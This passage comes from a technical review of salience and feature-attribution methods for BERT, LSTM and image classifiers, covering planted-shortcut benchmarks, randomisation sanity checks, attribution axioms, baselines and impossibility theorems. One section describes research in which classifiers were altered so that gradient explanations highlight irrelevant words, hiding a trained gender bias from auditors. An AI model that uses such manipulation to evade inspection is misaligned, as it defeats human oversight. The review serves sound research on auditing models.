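The two-token types imitate cues such as "3 out of 10". In an example of the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues call the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label "negative" because "zeroa" comes first, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, "positive". Reviews like the second teach the model that a lone special token has no meaning. They also make the model less likely to treat any text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

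Step 4 is to check both models on the test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data should get nearly everything right, and the model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Across three datasets and three shortcut types, the mixed-data models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate for BERT and 99.8 per cent for the LSTM, an older recurrent network. The models trained on the original data all got 50 per cent. The rest of the text therefore doesn't help to predict these labels, and a model that gets nearly all of them right must be using the shortcut.

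*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows why such checks are necessary. An earlier benchmark used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal, and its designers assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those pictures and found that the model could classify them from either the animal or the background alone. A method that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right.

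The checks leave a smaller gap for the two-token shortcuts. A model that used #0 and #1 but ignored the context token would still classify every text in the shortcut test set correctly, because the context token is always there. The models probably did learn the full rule, since a lone #0 or #1 in an ordinary training review doesn't predict the label. Neither check measures accuracy on texts with a lone token, which would show whether they did.

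### Scoring the methods

Bastings and colleagues use two measures. With k as the number of tokens in the shortcut,

precision@k = average over texts of (shortcut tokens among the top k) / k

mean rank = average over texts of the lowest position that any shortcut token occupies

If a method ranks "zeroa" first, "fun" second and "onea" fifth, its precision@2 is 0.5, because one of the top two tokens belongs to the shortcut. Its rank is 5, because a developer has to read five tokens to see the whole shortcut. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank of k.

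The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The two-token columns cover both two-token types. IG uses logits here, and LIME uses 3,000 masked versions of each text.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
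| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| GxI | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME, unknown-word token in the gaps | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10 on the LSTM, so even the weakest methods find something.

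Grad-L2 is clearly best on BERT. Its mean rank on every dataset rounds to 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs, the best possible values. On the LSTM it does well on single tokens in film reviews, but its precision on pairs is close to 0.5 on every dataset. On the long reviews its mean rank for pairs is 22 or 50, depending on the type. Most likely, it usually ranks one of the two tokens at the top and the other much further down.

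GxI does the reverse, finding every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but missing many on BERT. It would therefore have looked better than Grad-L2 in a test on the LSTM alone, and worse in a test on BERT alone. A method that finds an easy shortcut can also miss a harder one in the same model. On the LSTM, GxI's score drops from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for the token in context in long reviews.

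Someone who doesn't know which method suits a model might prefer LIME with 3,000 masks. Its lowest precision in the table is 0.59, while every other method falls below 0.5 at least once. However, it requires 3,000 runs per text, while Grad-L2 requires only one forward and one backward pass.

### Small choices with large effects

The first two rows of the table differ only in how they reduce the gradient to one number. Taking its length (Grad-L2) finds the shortcut in BERT almost every time, while taking its mean finds it less than half the time. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) had looked for single-token shortcuts in short film reviews with averaged versions of the gradient and IG, and found only 12 to 13 per cent of them. Bastings and colleagues attributed this to the averaging. Grad-L2 was the most useful method here, although others had dismissed it as unsuitable because it doesn't show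 whether a token counts for or against a prediction.

On the long reviews, GxI on BERT ranked the single shortcut token first in 59 per cent of texts, but the token's mean rank was 106. Its average rank in the other 41 per cent must have been about 257, at or near the bottom for reviews of roughly 200 tokens. GxI seems to have gone wrong because it often gave the token's score the wrong sign, even though the score was large nearly every time.

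BERT's design may explain this result, although the experiment did not test that. Before its first layer, BERT standardizes each token's embedding by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every number therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the slopes for a token must sum to zero. Doubling every number also leaves the output unchanged, so the products of slopes and numbers must sum to zero too. If the methods take the gradient before this step, the mean gradient and GxI are in theory zero for every token, and both methods rank tokens only by rounding error. These errors would tend to be larger for tokens with steep slopes and could have either sign, so a shortcut token would sometimes rank first and sometimes last. Grad-L2 avoids this problem because it squares the slopes, so they cannot cancel.

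The results for IG fit this explanation. With a baseline of zeros, IG had the same precision as GxI on BERT in all nine cases, whether it used logits or probabilities, and 100 or 1,000 points on the path. This is expected if shrinking the embeddings towards zero doesn't change the output until they reach zero. With the mask token as the baseline, precision on single tokens in short reviews rose from 0.29 to 0.71, but switching from logits to probabilities lowered it to 0.48. With padding as the baseline, precision was 0.79 on the same task but only 0.14 for the ordered pair. Using more points on the path barely mattered, so a user who doubts an IG score on BERT should check the baseline before adding points.

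LIME's precision depends on how many masked versions of the text it uses. For the ordered pair in long reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 masked versions, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing the removed tokens with the unknown-word token usually worked better than using the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because training the classifier exposes BERT to the unknown-word token but not to the mask token.

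All the results come from one checkpoint and one run of each model, on English texts with two classes. Small differences between methods could therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 probably isn't. The BERT model has about 109 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and Bastings and colleagues warn that models of a different size or depth may give different results. Applying the ranking to a newer model would therefore require rerunning the protocol on it. Their advice is limited to using Grad-L2 to check whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens. Ebert and colleagues later relied on these results when they clustered salience scores.

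### Do invented tokens stand for natural cues?

"Zeroa" differs from the cues that real classifiers pick up. It has no other meaning, usually occurs only once, and predicts the label in every text that contains the full shortcut. A real cue, such as a director's name, may point to the right label in 80 per cent of the reviews that mention it, and the model will weigh it against the rest of the text.

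Zhou and colleagues planted a cue made of ordinary words in 12,000 beer reviews. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Nothing else in the reviews predicts the label. A classifier that ignored the articles would get about 500 of the 1,000 test reviews right. Their BiLSTM got more than 970 right, so it must have used the articles.

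They measured how much of the total salience falls on a set of tokens F:

share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the tokens in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all tokens

where sᵢ is the score of token i. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words in the reviews and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, when a faithful method should have given them nearly all of it. This is more evidence against attention weights in a BiLSTM, which may have read the cue from the hidden states next to the articles.

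The experiment did not include gradient methods, so it is unclear whether Grad-L2 would have found the articles. It might not have, because a review contains many articles and any one of them gives the label away. The toy model with two insults has the same redundancy, and there Grad-L2 and GxI score both words at zero. A review with a single "zeroa" doesn't test for this problem, which might well arise when a word occurs ten times.

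Zhou and colleagues also planted decoys. They split each review in half and let the articles in only one half predict the label. In the other half, they made decoys by changing all the articles to "a" or all to "the" at random. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average, and the decoys in the first half received about 12.6 per cent. When the predictive articles were in the first half, they received 15.9 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across 11 training runs. All the models were more than 97 per cent accurate, so equally good models can produce very different attention scores. This is a reason to repeat Bastings and colleagues' experiments with several training runs, although gradients may vary less than attention.

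Making a planted cue more realistic makes it harder to know exactly which features the model relies on. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, kept each original label with probability r, flipped it otherwise, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark, that matched the new label. A classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most r (for r of 0.5 or more). A perfect classifier's accuracy is due entirely to the artefact when r = 0.5, but when r = 0.8 the bird also helps predict the label, so the model can use both.

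Shapley values can set a minimum for the artefact's share of the credit in that case. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the artefact alone gives 1, and the bird alone gives at most 0.8. The artefact therefore adds 0.5 if it is added first and at least 0.2 if it is added second. The average is at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, so the artefact's share should be at least 70 per cent. Any share from 70 to 100 per cent could be right, depending on how much the model uses the bird. SHAP scores followed the expected trend when the artefact was a watermark, but many other combinations of method and artefact gave shares outside that range.

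On the photographs, the methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Absence can be a cue too: if only the positive pictures carry a watermark, a model can classify a picture as negative because it has none. A text classifier could learn the same kind of rule, and the missing word would then have no token to receive a score. The shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem because both classes have a visible cue.

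### When the whole rule is known

Researchers can also simplify the data until they know the correct output for every possible input. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) did this with logical formulas in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. Their inputs are short rows of symbols that stand for true or false. Some symbols feed into AND, OR or XOR rules (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true), and others have no effect on the correct answer. They trained small convolutional networks and two-layer Transformers on 21 such datasets and based their main results on models that classified every test input correctly.

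They reasoned that an irrelevant input should never get a higher score than an input needed for the answer. For a true AND, for example, both inputs are needed, so both should score higher than all the irrelevant ones. They tested 14 methods and counted the share of cases in which at least one needed input fell below the highest-scored irrelevant input. Averaged over the datasets, and giving both classes equal weight, the figures for some of the methods were:

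| Method | Cases with a needed input ranked too low |
|---|---|
| IG | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Attention | 48% |

No method was reliable in any of the logical settings, and the ranking of the methods changed across settings. All of them had trouble with XOR, which is unsurprising because whether an XOR input counts for or against the answer depends entirely on the other input. Schwenke and Atzmueller think that text classification mostly involves rules like AND and OR, in which case the XOR results matter less in practice.

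These figures may make the methods look better than they are, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of treating negative scores for each method and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on this measure. But the test is also strict, because a single irrelevant input with a high score counts as a failure. Even when a network always gives the right class, an irrelevant input can shift its logit slightly, and a method that reflects this shift is faithful to the logit.

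IG ranked first in this test but did badly on BERT. The two tests used different models, data and rules, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that a ranking from one kind of ground truth is a poor guide to the ranking from another. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods on entirely artificial data, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive beside real datasets, but argues that they allow a thorough check before anyone uses a method on a real problem. Failure on a three-symbol rule is a good reason to distrust a method, but success wouldn't show that the method can handle a film review.

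### Cues that the model never learned

A method scores well on precision@k if it highlights the shortcut when the model uses it. But a method that always highlighted strange tokens, whatever the model, would also get a perfect score. To rule this out, researchers have to test the method on inputs that contain the cue, using a model that doesn't rely on it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, suggested that some methods are prone to such false positives on images, although Zhou and colleagues question whether that benchmark's ground truth is correct.

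Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms directly. In one task, models estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images of the youngest group. To test whether a model relied on the tag, they added it to images the model had placed in other groups and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time. They then showed tagged images to both kinds of model and compared each salience map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

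| Method | X-rays, model uses the tag | X-rays, model ignores it | Dog breeds, model uses the tag | Dog breeds, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, was best at finding a tag that the model used, but it also gave the most false alarms. The plain gradient's maps of the dog pictures highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. Both problems would have gone unnoticed in a test that counted only hits.

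In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a highlight depends on what the model has learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In the "confounded" version of the data, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures carried a translucent watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of the pictures of each animal carried it, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

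The confounded models learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 on confounded test pictures to 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced models scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then ran five methods, including IG and Grad-SHAP, on every test picture with and without the watermark. They measured

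relative importance = mean importance inside the watermark area / mean importance in the whole picture

The ratio was about 1 for test pictures without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, whether the watermark had been informative, uninformative or absent in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The importance scores therefore depended far more on whether the watermark was visible than on what the model had learned about it. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

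They also reversed the colour encoding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures stayed the same, and models trained on them were about as accurate as before. Yet Grad-SHAP and one other method now gave the watermark area *less* importance when the watermark was there, and so did IG for the confounded and balanced models. This may be because IG, with a baseline of zero, tends to give large scores to pixels encoded by large numbers.

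Part of this result can be explained without assuming that the methods failed. Clark and colleagues test whether a feature carries information about the label, which differs from whether it affects the model's output. The watermark received its highest importance scores in the models trained without watermarks. Those models' AUROC also fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful method should show this. The balanced models are stronger evidence against the methods, because watermarks hardly changed their performance. Even these models may need to detect the watermark to discount it, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. But if the watermark gets the same highlight in a model it misleads and a model that has learned to disregard it, a developer cannot use the highlight to find the fault.

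All this evidence comes from images, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of visibility is in text. A token with an unusual embedding could get a high GxI or IG score, as a bright pixel does. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-L2, which doesn't multiply by the embedding.

The results of Bastings and colleagues give some evidence that invented tokens don't attract high scores simply for being strange. If they did, all the methods should have found them in both models, but GxI often missed them in BERT, and Grad-L2 often missed one of a pair in the LSTM. Strangeness could still explain the results of Grad-L2 on BERT, where it gave the invented tokens top scores on every dataset. A suitable control would be a third BERT model trained on texts in which "zeroa" and "onea" occur equally often with both labels. If Grad-L2 still ranked them first, its precision of 0.99 would be much weaker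 evidence that it finds the tokens that matter to the model.

### Looking without knowing what to look for

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which tokens to look for, but a developer often doesn't, and may not even be looking at texts that contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found that salience maps of ordinary images without the tag did not reliably reveal that a model would react to the tag. When the planted cue was a slight background blur, the methods worked poorly even if the researchers knew about it.

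They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned that the model might rely on a false cue. For models that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but the only group that rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

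*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanation methods may detect false cues the user doesn't know about. The answer could also differ for text. Most people would notice a nonsense word at the top of a ranking but pass over a highlighted "the".

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a salience method before using it to interpret a real model. The developer trains a model that is certain to use a known cue, applies the method, and checks that the cue stands out. A developer who suspects that a model relies on names in film reviews could plant a real surname in place of "zeroa", and also train a second model for which the surname carries no information. The test can only cover the kinds of cue the developer has thought of.

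## Can general principles settle which method to trust?

Instead of planting cues, other researchers have looked for requirements that any trustworthy method should meet, whatever the model has learned. These are either practical tests or mathematical axioms.

### Scores from a network with random weights

Salience scores should at least depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into a test that needs no ground truth. They computed salience scores for a trained network, replaced its learned parameters with random numbers, and computed the scores again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so if a method gives it nearly the same scores, those scores can't help debug the trained network.

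They randomised the parameters layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the scores after each step. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A method that explains what a network learned about the labels should produce different scores for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

On image classifiers, the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which gave the most false alarms in the 2022 X-ray experiments, failed the parameter test because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare the method to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

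The results for IG and GxI depended on whether the comparison included the scores' signs. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Absolute scores stayed similar for much longer, and the outline of a bird in one picture was still visible after several layers had been randomized.

This is probably because both methods multiply a gradient by the input. For example, if four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 1, −2), GxI gives 0, 0, 0.9 and −1.6. If random parameters change the gradient to (−1, 3, −2, 1), GxI gives 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but a display of absolute scores still highlights the same two pixels.

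Text has no outlines to carry over in this way. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied the parameter test to a BERT classifier of short film reviews. They compared the scores before and after with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median for IG was close to zero, so IG passed. They explain that embeddings lack the visible structure of a picture, and that IG sums positive and negative values across each embedding, so the effect of the multiplication tends to cancel out.

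There are two reasons for caution, besides the small sample of ten sentences. First, cosine similarity takes account of signs, and IG also passed on images when the comparison did so, so the contrast between text and images may be partly due to the measure. Second, the planted-shortcut results suggested that IG with a baseline of zeros may rank BERT's tokens mostly by rounding error. If so, random parameters would change those errors too, and IG would pass the test even though its rankings gave no information about the model.

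Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make this objection in general form. The usual measure of similarity between two salience maps A and B contains the factor

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If a method ignores the model and returns fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result. In many networks the plain gradient also looks like noise, which may be part of why it does so well. Running a method twice on the same network would expose random numbers, but it wouldn't expose the gradient's noise, which is the same every time.

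Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful method's map should change only partly when a network's upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ doesn't respond to some feature of the input, neither does the whole network, whatever g is. A faithful method must give that feature a score near zero both before and after g is randomised, so the two maps will share some structure. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer unchanged, add to this similarity. In an image network with such connections, the outputs before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. BERT also has skip connections, so partial randomisation may leave more of it intact than users of the test assume.

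Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network and a random one may well both respond to it, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. They therefore designed tasks in which the map should highlight something different from what a random network would highlight. In one, each input combines two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Guided backpropagation now passed, and they conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

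The randomisation test also disagrees with deletion metrics. When Binder and colleagues replaced the top-scored patches of photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, GxI and IG. Ranking methods by deletion therefore gives a different order from ranking them by the randomisation test. Deletion metrics have their own faults, so this doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation. The randomisation test is still useful as Adebayo and colleagues proposed it, as a check to run before using a method. Passing it rules out very little, but a method has a serious problem if it fails on a task where the trained and random networks clearly respond to different things.

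### Nearly the same predictions, different gradients

The randomisation test checks whether salience scores change when the model changes. Scores can also change when the model's behaviour barely does. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that the gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models still gave the same answer as the originals for 99 per cent of film reviews and 98 per cent of sentence pairs.

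One version was meant to make the first word of the text look important. The table shows the percentage of texts in which that word scored highest, before and after the alteration.

| Scores from | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of GxI | 8.3 → 99.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.5 → 49.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.4 → 62.7 |
| IG | 2.2 → 2.8 | 0.3 → 2.5 | 5.6 → 5.6 |

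IG was hardly affected, though a stronger version of the alteration raised its figure for film reviews to 47.8.

The functions f(t) = t and g(t) = t + 0.01 · sin(1000t) show how this is possible. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but at t = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is about 6.6. IG averages the slope from 0 to 1, where the oscillations in g's slope nearly cancel, so it gives 1 for f and about 1.008 for g.

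Wang and colleagues attribute the resilience of integrated gradients (IG) to implementation invariance, the principle that two models with the same outputs on every input should get the same scores. The principle doesn't cover models whose outputs differ even slightly. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model with two inputs changes its output by at most 0.01. But x₁ and x₂ are equal all along IG's straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the ripple's slopes stay at 10 and −10. This adds 10 to one score and subtracts 10 from the other. IG can therefore be wrong about individual tokens even when its scores add up to almost exactly the right total.

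The altered models' gradient scores correctly measure local sensitivity, since those models do react sharply to tiny changes in the first word's embedding. But the scores are misleading about what would happen if someone replaced the word. People auditing a model that someone else built are most at risk. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier of surgeons' and physicians' biographies to have a strong gender bias, and found that the alteration hid the bias from gradient methods. Developers examining an honestly trained model needn't fear sabotage, but the experiment shows that we can learn little about a model's gradients from its predictions.

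### The axioms behind IG and Shapley values

Implementation invariance is one of several axioms that supporters of IG and Shapley values cite in their favour. Four of them matter here.

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline. If the logit is 3 for a review and 0.5 for the baseline, the scores sum to 2.5.
- **Sensitivity.** A token that changes the output gets a nonzero score. If a text differs from the baseline only in the word "not", and the two outputs differ, "not" can't score zero.
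- **Implementation invariance.** If one network computes 2 · x and another computes x + x, the scores are the same.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each token, a token's score depends only on its own contribution. In f = 2a + b², the score of a is what it would be if the model were just 2a.

IG satisfies all four, and so do Shapley values when a baseline replaces the missing tokens. But GxI violates sensitivity when the output has levelled off, and leave-one-out violates completeness in both toy models.

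Unlike a benchmark result, an axiom holds for every dataset and model. Sarpong and Commey value axioms for this reason, but they conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. The four axioms don't even settle the choice between IG and Shapley values, which assign different scores to the inputs when a function takes the minimum of two numbers. A developer may also not need some of the axioms. For example, someone who wants to know whether "eastwood" affected a verdict doesn't need the scores of all 20 tokens to add up to a particular total.

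### Choosing a baseline

The axioms also don't specify a baseline, and changing it can reverse the ranking of tokens. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number and the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂. For a text with embeddings (3, 5), the output is 11.

| Baseline | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Sum | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 · 3 = 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 − 0 = 11 |
| (2, 2) | 2 · (3 − 2) = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 | 11 − 6 = 5 |

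Token 1 ranks first with a baseline of zeros, but token 2 ranks first if the baseline is a filler token whose embedding is 2. In both rows, IG and Shapley values agree and satisfy all four axioms. The model is linear and we know it completely, so the complexity of neural networks can't explain the reversal. The problem also affects real models, as IG's results for planted shortcuts in BERT showed.

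Besides zeros, Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a random sample of training data, and a custom reference, such as a paraphrase of the sentence. Each gives a different comparison. With training samples, for example, the scores explain why the output differs from the average output.

A baseline can be chosen to fit a specific question. For the review that mentions "eastwood", a developer could use the same review with another actor's name as the baseline, assuming that both names are single tokens. Every other token is the same in both reviews, so IG multiplies its average gradient by zero. By completeness, "eastwood" gets the whole difference between the two outputs. That difference answers the developer's question, but running the model on both reviews gives the same number without any gradients.

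Shapley values also require deciding what counts as the model's output when some tokens are absent. One option fills the gaps from the baseline, regardless of which tokens remain. Another fills them with what usually accompanies the remaining tokens. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only if the features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

Suppose tokens a and b always occur together, in half of all texts, and the model's output depends only on b, so f = b. For a text that contains both, filling the gaps independently gives a score of 0 to a and 0.5 to b. If we instead fill them with what usually goes with the remaining tokens, a alone implies that b is present, so the output is 1 and the scores become 0.25 each. The model doesn't use a, but a gets half the credit because it predicts b. This version gives up linearity as defined above, but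 it avoids the main fault of deletion tests, which is that they run the model on texts that wouldn't occur.

### What complete and linear scores can't tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, go further and show that completeness and linearity can get in the way of answering a simple question. The question is how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value. For example, a user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and has to decide by looking only at the scores. The user can apply any rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. Two numbers describe how well a rule works:

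specificity = the lowest probability of answering "rises", over all models for which that is correct

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "falls", over all models for which that is correct

The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here, "no better than random guessing" means a total of at most 1, which you can get without using the scores, either by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

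The theorem's first main assumption is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the question is about. The second is that the models under consideration are varied enough that a model's behavior inside this range places almost no limit on its behavior outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

A small example with one feature, whose value is 3 and whose baseline is 0, illustrates the main idea. The user wants to know how a model behaves when the feature is between 2.5 and 3.5. Each of these models joins the listed points with straight lines.

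| Model | Output at 0 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 3 minus the output at 0. A and B get the same score even though they respond in opposite ways, so no rule can tell them apart from the score. A and C respond identically near 3, but their scores have opposite signs because their outputs differ at the baseline of 0. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, since some of the possible models depend on only one feature.

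Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for features that vary continuously, but developers who work with text usually want to know what removing or replacing whole words does. The same problem arises in that case. IG and Shapley values give the two toy models identical scores, although removing one token changes the output of only one of them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that gave the right answer for 99 per cent of models and the wrong one for the rest would have a specificity or sensitivity of zero. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity can't guarantee that IG scores on a trained classifier are informative, but it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative. Any confidence in them has to come from something else, such as evidence about the kinds of model that training tends to produce.

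Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, and certain baselines, they prove that the sign of the score doesn't match the direction of the effect in a quarter to a half of cases. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict what would happen if one feature changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in nearly all of these experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. We can't infer from these results how often IG misleads people about words, because none of the data was text and testing small changes favours methods that look only near the input.

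Some questions escape the theorem. If the change is small enough, the gradient alone can tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For anything else, the user can simply change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials this takes if the output can't change faster than L times the feature. The chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ after n trials is at least

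1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together, and for ten features they put it at roughly 20,000 trials.

Such queries are often easier with text because the alternatives are easy to list. A developer who suspects that a classifier reacts to "eastwood" can replace it with 100 other names in each review and count how often the classifier's output changes. This tests the suspicion directly. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a particular word has too many combinations to try them all, so a salience method may still be worth using to suggest what to try.

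### Correlated features and repeated training

A preprint from May 2026 presents another impossibility result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once:

- it is faithful, which here means that it puts the features in the order of a given model's own importance scores
- it is stable, meaning that it stays the same if someone retrains the model
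- it is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

When two features carry much the same information, a model from one training run may rely more on the first, and a model from another run more on the second. A complete ranking must put one feature ahead of the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one model's scores.

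Caraker and colleagues also checked by computer that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But the conclusion is close to obvious once we assume that the models' scores differ, and they acknowledge that the proof is simple. The interesting question is how often retraining changes the order. They trained 20 models made of decision trees on each of 77 public datasets, and in 68 per cent of the datasets at least one correlated pair swapped places in more than a tenth of the models. In a well-known dataset on breast cancer, two measurements of a tumour's size swapped places about half the time. But in a dataset of loans, the correlated features differed so much in importance that their order never changed.

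Their remedy is to average the scores across many retrained models and report a tie between features that the average can't separate. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But a developer debugging one particular classifier can give up stability, because what other training runs would have learned is irrelevant.

The theorem also gives little help in choosing which salience method to trust. It takes each model's importance scores as given, so a ranking that matches them counts as faithful even if the method that produced them was wrong about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what users can't learn from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but IG and Shapley values have both.

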